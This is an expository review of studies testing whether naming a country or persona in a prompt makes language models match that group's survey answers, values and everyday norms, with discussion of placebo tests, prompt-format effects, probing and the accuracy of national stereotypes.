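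On average, writing in a country's language does little to produce that country's answers, and stating the nationality works better in English than in the local language. Luther and Brown found a similar pattern when they compared the United States and China. Compared with an unlabelled English prompt, switching to Chinese reduced the models' total distance from China by 15%, switching to Chinese and adding a Chinese label reduced it by 22%, and keeping the prompt in English and adding a Chinese label reduced it by 30%.

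The labels worked much better on some topics than on others. With English prompts, the correlation was 0.78 for individualism but only 0.35 for uncertainty avoidance. Agreement was high on the importance of religion and on whether casual sex or sex before marriage can be justified. On the importance of politics, the correlation was negative whichever prompt the researchers used. They point out that models can imitate large differences between countries more easily than subtle ones. The dinner invitation may be one of the harder cases, since it depends on small differences in how people refuse.

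Because a correlation across countries can hide a consistent bias, the study also compared the model's answers with people's one country at a time, across 23 questions. When an English prompt asked for an Indian person's answers, they correlated 0.20 with the real Indian averages and 0.67 with the German ones. In this case, asking in Hindi raised the correlation with India to 0.33, but the correlation with Germany was still higher, at 0.61. With an English prompt and a Chinese label, the correlations were 0.43 with China and 0.75 with Germany. With the Arab label, the correlation was higher with Egypt (0.48) than with Germany (0.39). Rigouts Terryn and Bulté conclude that labels do not overcome a systematic bias towards the values of four of the countries studied: the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

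Some of the models' attempts to sound local were crude. When told to answer as a Russian, Llama began several replies with "Comrade, my answer is". The preprint also shows that a default profile can be fragile, because the models sometimes answered as machines when the prompt did not tell them to answer as humans. GPT-4 called leisure not at all important in some replies, because an AI doesn't need any, and very important in others.

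In all of these experiments, the model answered as a member of the group. An assistant usually talks to a member instead, and the same label may have less effect there. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* compared the two on 101 questions derived from the World Values Survey, using GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen model. It also tested prompts that asked the model to forecast how people in the country would answer. Forecasting moved the answers towards the survey data most reliably in three of the four models. Naming the user's country or assigning the model a nationality often changed the answers a lot, but not always in the right direction. The line "the user is from Japan" is therefore one of the less reliable kinds of prompt. A developer might do better to ask the model first what people in a Japanese office would expect, and then use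 that in the advice.

### Eight models and Hofstede's questionnaire

The weakest results for labels come from Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*. They gave Hofstede's 24 questions to eight models, first without a label and then with an instruction to answer as an average person from China, France, India, Iran, Japan or the United States. They asked each question 50 times per condition and converted the average answers into scores on six dimensions. For each country, they then added up the gaps between these scores and the country's published ones.

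Their percentages for models and for countries are not comparable, because they divide the change by the total distance with labels for models and by the total distance without labels for countries. The percentages in the table are the change divided by the total distance without labels, summed over the six countries.

| Model | Distance without label | Distance with label | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
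| Mistral Large | 1,234 | 931 | −24.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1,037 | 792 | −23.6% |
| GPT-5 | 1,174 | 1,006 | −14.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,215 | 1,050 | −13.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1,011 | 896 | −11.3% |
| GPT-4 | 710 | 668 | −5.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1,015 | 978 | −3.6% |
| Llama 3.1 | 699 | 962 | +37.6% |
| All eight | 8,094 | 7,284 | −10.0% |

Seven of the eight models improved slightly. The average gap on one dimension fell from about 28 points to about 25, on a scale of roughly 0 to 100. Llama 3.1 got much worse, partly because it started with the smallest distance. With labels, its distance was in the middle of the group.

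By country, the distance fell by 22% for India, 19% for Japan, 17% for China and 13% for the United States. It rose by 3.5% for Iran and 13.6% for France. Without Llama, the distance for Iran falls by 2.7% and the increase for France shrinks to 5.8%.

Even when the prompt named France, every model's answers were closer to the United States than to France. The French label reduced the models' total distance from the United States from 1,028 to 909, almost as much as the American label did (to 892). Luther and Brown take this as a sign that American culture dominates how the models represent the West.

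These distances deserve some caution because of how Hofstede's manual calculates a score. For power distance, the formula is

PDI = 35(m07 − m02) + 25(m20 − m23) + C

where m07 is the average answer to question 7, on a scale from 1 to 5, and so on. A one-point change in the average answer to a single question therefore moves the score by 25 or 35 points. The constant C shifts all the scores up or down together, and researchers choose it themselves. Luther and Brown chose constants that centre their models' scores on 50. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté point out that Hofstede's published country scores contain constants that he did not report, which in their view makes it impossible to compare absolute scores.

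The choice of constant can change whether a label appears to help. Suppose a country's published score is 60, and a model scores 50 without a label and 66 with one. The gap shrinks from 10 to 6. If the constant were 8 points higher, the model would score 58 and 74, and the gap would grow from 2 to 14. Correlations across countries avoid this problem because adding a constant doesn't change them. Luther and Brown's totals are best read as a rough indication of how much each model improved.

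The difference between two of a model's own scores doesn't depend on the constant either. GPT-5 scored 92 points higher on individualism with the American label than with the Japanese one. That is nearly the full width of the scale, and The Culture Factor's current scores put Japan above the United States, so the labels evidently moved GPT-5's answers too far. Abels and colleagues found the opposite problem in Gemma 4, whose answers consistently moved too little towards the country in the prompt.

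### Whether dimension scores add anything

Developers could try to control this movement by giving the model scores on cultural dimensions. Dai and colleagues' system blends national profiles with an estimate of the user's own style, and they describe Hofstede's scores as "soft style indicators". The system classes each score as low (below 35), medium or high (above 65), and each level has a written instruction. The model is told to show respect for hierarchy and phrase pushes as suggestions when power distance is high, and to speak as an equal when it is low.

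This makes the numbers easier for a model to use, but discards most of their precision. In the earlier example of a user with a mixed Japanese and Australian profile, the national averages gave a power distance score of 50, and the user's messages lowered it to 40. Both scores count as medium, so the model would get the same instruction.

Dai and colleagues compared their method with ordinary labels on a test in which a model has to identify the emotion that fits a story in a particular culture. The scores for Google's Gemma 3 on the text-only version were:

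- 31.4 with no adaptation
- 31.7 when the model played a member of the culture in the first person
- 34.8 with role-play in the third person
- 41.2 with the single best-fitting national profile
- 41.9 with the full blend of profiles

The large improvement is from role-play to a single profile. The dimension scores may not be the reason, because the system also extracts facts from the dialogue, tracks what the other person seems to believe and plans its reply. In a separate test of simulated conversations, removing the cultural profiles lowered the overall rating from 3.80 to 3.61. Removing the memory lowered it to 3.65, so the profiles were not clearly more important than the other parts. None of the comparisons included a version of the system with country names in place of the scores, or one with the scores scrambled.

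Abels and colleagues come closer to a direct test, though with a different kind of information. They took real respondents' answers to the questions behind the cultural map and rewrote each one as a short description of a value. A model then read one respondent's descriptions and answered other World Values Survey questions as that person. The researchers averaged the results over many respondents to get a prediction for the country. They tested a dozen models, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, on the United Kingdom and nine countries near the edges of the map.

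The value descriptions predicted national averages better than a country's name did for most combinations of model and country, with the largest improvements for countries such as Ghana that are scarce in training data. Adding nationality to the descriptions made only a modest difference, but it made a large one when the model otherwise had only demographic facts such as age and education. This suggests that a country's name mainly substitutes for information about values.

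The result only partly supports using dimension scores. Written descriptions did much better than a list of the respondent's raw survey answers, so a sentence about independence may also work better than "individualism 62". The descriptions also came from individuals' own answers, whereas a Hofstede score is a national average. A developer who wanted the same benefit for one user would have to ask that user some questions.

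### Agreement with an average

All these experiments score a model on how well it matches a country's average answers or the country's position relative to others. *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (2025) describes the World Values Survey as representing a country's mainstream views, not the full range. If half of a country rates divorce at 1 out of 10 and the other half at 9, a model that always answers 5 has zero error even though nobody gave that answer. Abels and colleagues found that the models' answers varied much less than real people's, even with value descriptions, and comparing averages cannot detect this difference.

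The map also reduces ten answers to two coordinates, so errors might cancel out if a model overstated how happy people are and understated how much they trust one another. The map is well known among social scientists. Abels and colleagues suggest that models may recover its cultural associations more easily than those of less documented subjects. If so, labels would work less well elsewhere than good results on the map suggest.

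Moving answers closer to a country's average can also make them worse for an individual user. Naming Jordan moved GPT-4o's answers almost all the way to the Jordanian average. For a Jordanian whose views are closer to the average Finn's, the answers without the label would have been a better match.

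## Whether the change comes from the culture named

A label can bring a model's answers closer to a country's survey data for reasons unrelated to that country. In Luther and Brown's tests, a French label moved eight models' answers almost as far towards US survey data as an American label did. Even a detail with no connection to culture might change a model's advice about the dinner invitation.

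Some countries may also look well matched by chance. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models gave similar answers for different countries, near the middle of the scale on almost all six cultural dimensions. A country whose real score is near the middle would then seem well matched whatever label the prompt contained.

### Placebo tests

Drug trials deal with a similar problem by giving some patients a placebo. Some of them get better anyway, so only the extra improvement among patients who took the drug is evidence that it works. The equivalent in a prompt is a detail that shouldn't matter, such as "the user lives at house number 8". Researchers can also keep the cultural label and ask a question whose answer is the same everywhere, such as a chemistry problem. If the answers shift as much in these cases as they do for an etiquette question with a cultural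 label, the size of the shift is not evidence that the model contains any information about the culture.

Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?*, ran this test on Llama 3, Mistral, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Their prompts described a person using one of nine kinds of detail. Four were connected with culture (country of residence, name, favourite food and words for relatives), and five served as placebos (disease, hobby, favourite programming language, favourite planet and house number). Each kind had 30 variants, each written in five wordings. The questions covered regional etiquette, inferences that depend on culture, common-sense ethics and science. A model that used culture sensibly would vary its answers most when a cultural detail accompanied a culturally sensitive question.

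Only GPT-4 behaved roughly like this. The other three models' answers varied about as much with placebos as with cultural details. On 50 science questions, Llama changed 7 answers when the prompt mentioned India and 14 when it mentioned biryani, although neither should have changed any.

Llama's explanations suggest what went wrong. One question was whether it was acceptable to pick a neighbour's prized roses. When the prompt described a learner of the programming language Groovy, Llama judged the grammar of the sentence and answered yes, but for a learner of Java it treated the question as a moral one and answered no.

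In the preprint, Mukherjee and colleagues concluded that most models were not ready for culture-specific applications built through prompts alone. In the published abstract, they limit their doubts to models that are unstable when a prompt contains arbitrary details. They add that some of the "neutral" questions were culturally sensitive. In the ethics set, for example, GPT-4's answers varied most on dilemmas that cultures might resolve differently. Some of the variation on "neutral" questions may therefore have been reasonable.

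The test also measures only how much answers vary, not whether they shift in a consistent direction. Suppose a Japanese label moves ten answers one point each towards indirectness, while a house number moves five answers one point towards indirectness and five one point away from it. The average size of the shift is one point in both cases, but only the Japanese label has a consistent effect.

Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024), in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, found a similar pattern when GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated the politeness and offensiveness of short texts on five-point scales. Placebos such as star signs and favourite colours sometimes changed the ratings more than demographic labels did. But no particular star sign or colour had a notable effect, whereas some demographic labels did. Claude's politeness ratings differed from those it gave without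 a label by 0.16 points on average when the prompt described someone aged 18 to 24, and by 0.26 when it described someone over 65. These differences are small, and the researchers ran each experiment only once, but the results suggest that a large placebo effect can coexist with a real effect of the label.

Even when the culture named does change the answer, the change is unwelcome if the question has nothing to do with culture. *Counterfactual Cultural Cues Reduce Medical QA Accuracy in LLMs* (2026) added cultural identities and background details to 150 medical licensing exam questions, producing 1,350 altered versions. None of the additions was meant to affect the correct answer. The study also included a version with neutral extra text, to check whether longer questions were simply harder. The cultural details lowered accuracy. A label stored in a user's profile could have a similar effect,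 because it may accompany every question the user asks, including medical ones.

### Wording and answer format

A label's effect also depends on the words around it. In *Sensitivity, Performance, Robustness*, Beck, Schuff and colleagues (2023) asked 17 models to classify texts, for instance as toxic or not, from the perspective of people described by gender, race, age, education and politics. Adding these profiles improved accuracy by up to 8 percentage points, but in the most extreme cases it changed more than 80% of a model's classifications. The results varied a lot with the phrasing of the prompt and also differed between models. The researchers found no text for which the profiles changed every model's classification.

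Phrasing can matter a great deal even when the label stays the same. Lutz and colleagues compared nine common types of prompt, all in English, that asked models to describe themselves as members of various American groups. When the prompt used the form "Think of a Hispanic woman", 98.8% of the self-descriptions that one model, OLMo-2-32B, wrote for Hispanic personas were not in English. When a mock interview introduced the same identities, all of the model's self-descriptions were in English.

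The choice of prompt mattered less on survey questions. For the best model, the average distance between its answers and those of real group members was 0.12 with the interview format and an explicit label, and about 0.14 with most other prompts, compared with 0.25 for random answers. Two of the largest models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, did worse than random answers. Llama often identified the most popular answer correctly but put almost all its probability on it, as if everyone in the group agreed.

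Changing the layout of the answer options can shift a model's answers by as much as real countries differ from one another. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three other leading models 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had also answered. They reversed the order of the options, so that "very important" came last instead of first, and separately varied whether the model had to reply with a number or with the full text of an option. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. Two researchers could therefore place the same model near different countries because they had listed the options differently.

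Leaving out an answer option can also affect a study's conclusion. An earlier study by Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between outcomes such as saving ten lives in the United States and saving ten in Nigeria. Its main findings did not hold up when Khan and colleagues gave a model the option of indifference.

Khan and colleagues also tried to steer models towards particular cultures with optimized prompts, and got erratic answers unlike those of people. Eren and colleagues had more success with optimized instructions, but scored them on only the ten questions behind the cultural map. Because answers can depend on how the prompt is written, some newer studies test more than one version. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) runs each of its 23 models with a second, interview-style prompt. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, by Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, compares six ways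 of conveying the same persona.

### A test on 30 European countries

Wang's study of silicon sampling is the most thorough test of what a country's name contributes. It used 42 questions from the eleventh round of the European Social Survey and 685 respondents from each of 30 countries. Two small open models, Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion), answered for every respondent. The full profile given to the models contained 20 facts about the respondent, including country, age, education, income, political orientation and household size.

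The correlations again compare real national averages with averages of the model's answers, and the medians are across questions. The main results below are for Qwen answering in the first person, which did better than Llama.

Adding the country's name to gender, age and birth year raised the median correlation from −0.03 to 0.52, and Qwen did equally well with the name alone. Nothing else in the name-only profile differed between countries, so the name must have supplied the information about how the countries rank.

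More detailed profiles brought no consistent improvement. With all 20 facts in the profile, the correlation was 0.44, lower than with the name alone. The correlation fell when Wang added facts about politics to the short profile. It also fell when Wang added facts about education, work and income, mostly because of household income. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) reports that adding demographic attributes to a prompt could also reduce agreement with human judgements in five open models.

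### What happens with the wrong country

Wang also gave every respondent's profile a wrong country and left the other facts unchanged. If the correlations came only from those other facts, this would have no effect. The table shows the median correlation with the respondents' real countries, for questions where a higher number means more of the thing asked about.

| Country in the profile | Median correlation |
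|---|---|
| Correct name | 0.56 |
| No name | 0.40 |
| Wrong name | 0.34 |

A wrong name gave worse results than no name, so the name did affect the model's answers. The effect was modest, with a median per-question difference of −0.096 between the wrong name and no name (95% interval −0.142 to −0.003). Wang tested wrong names only on Qwen, but removing the correct name also lowered Llama's correlations on most of these questions.

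However, the wrong name did not make the answers match the country it named. Suppose the profiles of Finnish respondents say they live in Bulgaria. If the name determined the answers, they should match Bulgaria's real averages about as well as answers from real Bulgarians' profiles do, and the median correlation should be close to 0.56. The answers' correlation with the named countries was only 0.012 higher than with the respondents' real countries, and the interval around that difference included zero.

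The other facts in the profile probably explain part of this. Education levels, household types and other details differ between countries, so a classifier could identify the right country from a full profile without the country's name 28.7% of the time, compared with 3.3% by chance. The model therefore received a Bulgarian label along with other facts that pointed to Finland, and its answers may have reflected both. These other facts also explain why the correlation was as high as 0.40 without any country name.

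So naming a country changes the answers and gives some information about how countries rank, but the answers do not reliably match that country's. An assistant could face the same conflict if a profile lists "Japan" while the user's messages describe an office in Rotterdam.

### Why some rankings came out backwards

With the full profile, the model ranked countries in roughly the reverse of their real order on 11 of the 42 questions. The correlation was 0.82 for trust in the police but −0.82 for whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish.

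The numbering of the answers explains this reversal better than a mistaken picture of European attitudes to homosexuality does. On the question about gay men and lesbians, 1 means strong agreement and 5 means strong disagreement. Human respondents see these meanings on a card, but for 39 of the 42 questions the model saw only a range such as "1-5". If it took 5 to mean strong agreement, its answers would rank the most tolerant countries as the least tolerant, even if it knew which ones they were. Ten of the 11 reversed rankings came from the 13 questions numbered in this direction.

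Wang tested this explanation on 22 questions by stating in words what the lowest and highest numbers meant. With numbers alone, adding the country's name improved the rankings on ordinary questions and worsened them on reverse-numbered ones. With the endpoints in words, the name improved the rankings on all ten ordinary questions and on eight of the ten reverse-numbered ones in the main analysis. Llama showed much the same pattern. Qwen's median correlation on these questions rose from about 0.32 to 0.65. With the endpoints in words but no country name, it was 0.39.

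The model apparently had more usable information about countries than its answers in the original format showed. A poor survey result can therefore understate how much information a model has. Two studies with the same model and questions can also disagree because only one explained the scale. Abels and colleagues, for example, stated the meaning of every answer in their prompts. Advice about a dinner invitation doesn't involve a numbered scale, so this mistake should not affect it.

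### A comparison without a language model

To test whether a simpler method does as well, Wang estimated each country's average from the real survey averages of its regional neighbours, without a language model. The median correlation was 0.55, which is better than Qwen's 0.44 with the full profile but too close to the 0.52 from the country's name alone to count as a real difference.

Estimates from the neighbours were far closer to the actual values. Their median error was 0.056 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.180 for Qwen with the full profile, and they were more accurate on 41 of the 42 questions. On a question with answers from 0 to 10, these errors would be about 0.6 and 1.8 points. Qwen's error included a constant shift on each question. Subtracting that shift would cut the error by more than half, but a researcher needs real survey answers to know how large it is.

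The neighbours' average requires survey data from neighbouring countries, which a language model doesn't need. Wang accepts that a model may be useful for a rough ranking where nobody has surveyed comparable countries, provided researchers have checked the model's answers on the topic against real data elsewhere. Where a researcher already has the neighbours' data, Wang's results support using the average rather than the model.

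### Two people from the same country

A country's name cannot distinguish two people who live there. To see whether the models used the rest of the profile to tell such people apart, Wang compared their answers with those of the real respondents within each country. The median correlation was at most 0.028 for any combination of model and prompt, which corresponds to less than 0.1% of the variation in people's answers. When Wang repeated a run with Qwen, about 95% of the variation in its answers within a country changed randomly between runs. Asking Qwen to predict the person's answer instead of playing the person made no detectable difference.

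The profiles did contain useful information. A simple regression, which predicts an answer from a weighted sum of facts about the respondent, reached a median correlation of 0.210 using only age, gender, education, income and position on the left-right scale. The regression therefore explained about 4% of the variation within a country. The comparison favours the regression, because Wang calculated its weights from the respondents' real answers, while the language model had none to learn from. But 0.210 is a low correlation, and the model fell far below it despite having all five facts and many more. Stating the scale endpoints in words raised the model's correlation on the 22 questions from 0.010 to 0.079, still far below 0.210.

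Suchecki and Florès found a much closer match than Wang did, with a correlation of 0.28 between Gemini's answers and those of the people its personas were based on. Their profiles included personal values. The two studies' measures are not directly comparable, but the result suggests that models can make more use of a person's values than Wang's models made of demographic facts.

### Is country simply the best cue?

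A defender of labels could reply that relying heavily on country is sensible. If country is the most informative fact in the profile for predicting national averages, a good forecaster would also give it the most weight and adjust only slightly for age or household size. On this view, the small benefit from richer profiles is weak evidence about whether the model relies on stereotypes.

Wang answers that a forecaster who weighed facts well would not get worse when given more relevant ones, yet adding education, work and income lowered the correlation. This objection is reasonable but not decisive, because the correlation clearly fell when Wang added these facts to a short profile, but removing them from the full profile had an effect small enough to be noise.

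The results within countries are stronger evidence against the reply. Giving most weight to country doesn't help when the model compares two Germans, so a sensible forecaster would turn to age, education and politics. The regression shows that these facts have some predictive value, but the model got almost nothing from them.

The reply could still be right about national averages. Wang says that none of the experiments can distinguish accurate knowledge of a country from a stereotype that happens to rank countries correctly. Either would be specific to the country named and would produce worse answers when the wrong country was named.

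Another reason for caution is that Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B are much smaller than the models behind current commercial assistants. In the 2024 placebo tests, GPT-4 was much more stable than the smaller models, so a larger model might make better use of both the label and the rest of the profile. However, Khan and colleagues found unstable answers in a Llama model with 405 billion parameters, and Lutz and colleagues got their best survey results from one of their smallest models. Wang's survey also covers only European countries and Israel, and all the prompts were in English. Wang recommends testing larger and commercial models, and using surveys from outside Europe.

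### Looking for nationality inside the model

Researchers can also look for a label's effects inside a model. Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every word or piece of a word in the text. A probe is a simple classifier used to predict some property, such as the nationality in the prompt, from these numbers.

In *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*, Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026) had Google's Gemma 3 4B write 270 introductions to research articles in the persona of a British or Chinese academic or student. A probe of the model's hidden states identified the persona's nationality with 96.8% accuracy in cross-validation, and correctly classified all 54 texts in a separate test set. A classifier that used only the words of the finished texts did no better than guessing. The British and Chinese texts also did not differ significantly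 in grammar or in how often they used cautious or emphatic wording.

The probe shows that information about nationality was present while the model was writing, but not that the model used it. Some trace of it is unsurprising, because the prompt stated the nationality and the model could draw on the prompt at every word. Another probe identified whether the persona was a student or a postdoctoral researcher with 94% accuracy. A placebo, such as a house number, would help here too, because a probe might recover it just as easily. To find out whether the hidden states affect the text, researchers would have to alter them and see whether the writing changed, which Jackson and colleagues did not do.

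A probe's accuracy also doesn't show whether the model's associations with a nationality are correct. Where the probe found the strongest signs of nationality in the text, the British persona used more hedges, such as "perhaps", and more boosters, such as "clearly". Earlier research on real abstracts had found fewer hedges but more boosters in Chinese-medium journals than in English-medium ones. The model's associations therefore match that research for hedges but contradict it for boosters.

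## Whether the model's picture of a group is accurate

The third premise in the case for labels is that the model's picture of a group matches what the group's members report about themselves. A model's training text contains both such reports and common beliefs about the group. If those beliefs were accurate, it wouldn't matter much which kind of text the model learned from.

### Beliefs about national character

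In *National Character Does Not Reflect Mean Personality Trait Levels in 49 Cultures*, Terracciano, Abdel-Khalek and colleagues (2005) asked 3,989 people, mostly students, to describe the typical member of their own culture. Participants used 30 five-point scales between opposites, such as "anxious, nervous, worrying" and "at ease, calm, relaxed". Each scale matched one of the 30 traits in a standard personality test, which groups them into five broad factors, including extraversion and conscientiousness. The researchers compared these beliefs with test results from many of the same cultures, in which people had described either themselves or somebody they knew well.

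Any two raters from the same culture agreed only slightly about its typical member, with a median correlation of 0.17. Averaging many raters still gives a stable result. If *k* raters correlate at *r* with one another, the reliability of their average is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With this study's average of 81 raters per culture and *r* = 0.17, this gives 0.94. Another 81 raters would therefore produce almost the same picture of the typical German or Chilean, which makes it a widely shared belief but not necessarily a correct one.

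People's beliefs about the typical member of their own culture usually didn't match the results of personality tests. The median correlation between the two across cultures was 0.04. On a conscientiousness scale with an average of 50, German raters placed the typical German at 59.5, and Chilean raters placed the typical Chilean at 38.4. When people described individuals they knew, Germany averaged 52.3 and Chile 52.2.

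The beliefs also seem exaggerated. Raters scored the typical German-speaking Swiss 28 points higher for conscientiousness than the typical Indonesian, while the largest gap between any two cultures in descriptions of individuals was 8 points. This comparison is rough, because ten points on the belief scale represent a standard deviation of raters' opinions, which may not be the same amount of conscientiousness as ten points on the test.

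All these raters were describing their own compatriots, so people can evidently be wrong about their own group. A model could therefore learn an inaccurate national stereotype from text written entirely by that nation's members. Some stereotypes are more accurate. Terracciano and colleagues note that people in many countries believe women are warmer and men more assertive, and that personality tests show small differences in those directions.

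### Whether the personality tests are right

The result depends on the test averages being correct, and critics have good reasons to doubt them. Heine, Buchtel and Norenzayan (2008), in *What do cross-national comparisons of personality traits tell us?*, compared several measures of national conscientiousness with behavioural and demographic indicators, such as the speed of postal workers and the accuracy of clocks in banks. The indicators correlated strongly with beliefs about national character, but not with people's descriptions of themselves or their acquaintances, which suggests that the stereotypes were more accurate than the tests.

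Heine and colleagues mainly blame the reference-group effect, in which people rate themselves by comparison with those around them. Terracciano and colleagues had anticipated this objection and replied that the effect should make all countries' averages nearly equal, whereas the averages vary systematically and are similar whether people describe themselves or are described by others. This is a good argument that the effect hasn't erased every difference, but both kinds of description could be distorted in the same way, since an acquaintance probably uses the same local standard.

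People in different countries may also answer questionnaires differently. Replication Index's *Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Personality* (2020) discusses the habits of agreeing with statements regardless of their content and choosing flattering answers. Both may artificially lower Japan's conscientiousness score, which could explain why the tests don't confirm the common belief that Japanese people are more conscientious than Americans. Individual questions can also be misleading. *Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship* (Allik, Realo and McCrae, 2023) mentions a question about enjoying roller coasters, intended to measure excitement seeking. Few people in the Philippines said yes, but roller coasters are rare there.

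Another puzzle, which Jarrett (2012) points out in *Is a taste for extreme answers distorting cross-cultural comparisons of personality?*, is that conscientious people tend to earn more and live longer than their compatriots, yet richer countries with longer life expectancy have lower average conscientiousness. Bad measurement could explain this, but correlations can also reverse between individuals and groups without any measurement error, as they did in Robinson's figures for immigrants and illiteracy.

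The behavioural indicators have a weakness too. A rich country can afford accurate clocks and a fast postal service, and people may infer from these that its inhabitants are conscientious. Beliefs about conscientiousness would then correlate with the accuracy of the clocks even if the inhabitants were no more conscientious than anyone else. So the 2005 result remains strong evidence that national stereotypes don't match personality tests, but it is weaker evidence that the stereotypes are false, especially for conscientiousness.

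A language model's picture of a group may depend more on how its members write than on their personalities. Canadians and Americans have similar average personality profiles, but opposite beliefs about what their typical compatriot is like. In *National character stereotypes mirror language use*, people rated the personality of an imaginary speaker who used the words most typical of Canadian tweets, and of another who used the words most typical of American tweets. Across 30 traits, the differences between these two speakers correlated 0.85 with the differences between the two national stereotypes.

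A model could therefore pick up the stereotype of agreeable Canadians from Canadians' own tweets, even if no tweet mentioned national character. Using the stereotype to predict how patient a particular Canadian is would be a mistake, but it might be useful for wording a message to one, because the difference in language is real.

### Answers that resemble outsiders' imitations

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tested more directly whether a model reproduces a group's picture of itself or outsiders' picture of it. The study recruited 3,200 people in the United States and covered 16 identities, based on race, gender, age and disability. For each identity, some participants were members of the group answering as themselves, and others were outsiders imitating a member. Four models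 answered the same questions with the identity in the prompt.

The answers were free text, so the researchers converted each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For every model answer, they found the closest answer by a member and the closest by an outsider, then tested whether the member's or the outsider's was nearer on average. They repeated the comparison with five other measures of similarity.

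When asked what it is like to belong to the group, the models gave answers significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. The comparisons overlap a good deal because they apply six measures to each of four models. On political questions, the pattern was weaker for White people but also appeared for women and Generation Z. Even on immigration, GPT-4, answering as a person with impaired vision, mentioned not being able to see the crowds at the border.

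Wang and colleagues attribute this to how people write online. Few people state their race or disability before giving an opinion about something else, so text that names a group may well come from an outsider. For example, White Americans seldom mention being White, but other people do remark on it. If this explanation is correct, prompts that use a name should produce more accurate answers than prompts that use a label, because people's names often appear alongside what they write. Names such as "Darnell Pierre" did bring most models' answers closer to those of Black participants than the label "Black man" did, but the effect was much less clear for White participants.

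Part of the resemblance could come from vagueness. A model and a person who lacks an experience will probably both describe it in general terms, which would make their answers similar even if the model had learned nothing from outsiders. The eyesight example is hard to explain this way, however. The models date from 2023, and the researchers make no claim about systems trained in very different ways.

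### Everyday norms in 90 societies

Questions about ordinary behaviour avoid some of the trouble with personality tests, because people can say fairly directly whether arguing at a party is acceptable. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) used a survey in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated such scenarios from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate). The 150 scenarios combined 15 behaviours with 10 situations. The researchers asked four models to estimate the average rating in each society, without asking them to play a member of it.

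The table shows the correlation between estimated and real ratings, both across scenarios within a society and across societies for the same scenario. It also shows the spread of the estimates between societies as a share of the spread of the real ratings.

| Model | Correlation within a society | Correlation across societies | Share of real spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 49% |
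| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.33 | 47% |

The models were good at estimating which behaviours people in a society accept. On average across the societies, Claude's estimates were closer to a society's average rating than 82% of its own respondents' personal ratings were. But much of this knowledge applies nearly everywhere, such as that laughing suits a party better than a funeral. A country label is supposed to add information about how societies differ, and the models did poorly on those differences. They underestimated how far apart the societies were, which is called compression, and could only weakly predict which ones were stricter about a given scenario.

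Noise in the survey explains little of this. Correcting for it raised the correlations across societies to between 0.26 and 0.40, and the share of the real spread to between 47% and 54%. It also seems to matter little that about 70% of respondents were students, whom the models may not have been describing. Students' averages were almost identical to the full sample's, and asking GPT-5 about students specifically raised its correlation only from 0.28 to 0.30.

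Compression looks like a fault that a developer could fix by stretching the estimates, but that would make them worse. Suppose the estimates for one scenario have the right average across societies, and their spread is *c* times the real spread. If they correlate *r* with the real ratings, their average squared error, compared with giving every society the same average rating, is

1 + c² − 2rc

GPT-5's typical values, *c* = 0.49 and *r* = 0.27, give 0.98, so treating the societies differently reduces the squared error by only about 2%. Stretching the estimates to the full spread (*c* = 1) gives 1.46, an increase of nearly half, because it magnifies the wrong differences along with the right ones. The error is smallest when *c* equals *r*, so with *r* at 0.27, estimates that made the societies look even more alike would have been more accurate.

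GPT-5's correlations across societies were much higher for some behaviours than for others, averaging 0.62 for kissing on the mouth and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. All four models did better on behaviours that respondents considered vulgar, even after the researchers allowed for how much societies differed. The researchers suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences of this kind, though 15 behaviours are too few to be sure. Declining a manager's dinner invitation wasn't in the survey, but the correlation for it would probably be closer to that for talking than to that for kissing.

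The models' errors were larger for poorer countries, but this doesn't necessarily mean the models had learned less about how those countries differ from others. Most or all of the link between poverty and error disappeared when the researchers accounted for how unusual a society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied between scenarios. When a society accepted a behaviour one point more than average, GPT-5's estimate rose by about 0.25 points for Western and African societies and 0.38 for Asian ones. All these figures are low, and the Western figure is no higher than the others.

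In the 16 societies where the researchers tried it, asking in the local language raised the correlations slightly, by 0.04 to 0.12. The spread of Claude's estimates between societies doubled from 41% to 82% of the real spread, but the estimates followed the real differences only slightly more closely, so some of the extra variation was misleading. Algeria and Saudi Arabia had used the same Arabic questionnaire, and none of the models reproduced the differences between them in either language.

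The models' pictures may also be out of date. Eriksson and colleagues also asked the models to estimate each society's ratings twenty years earlier, and compared the estimated changes with an older survey of 26 of the societies. Guessing that every scenario had become more acceptable would have given the right direction 56% of the time. Gemini was right 65% of the time, but the other three models were right only 46% to 52% of the time.

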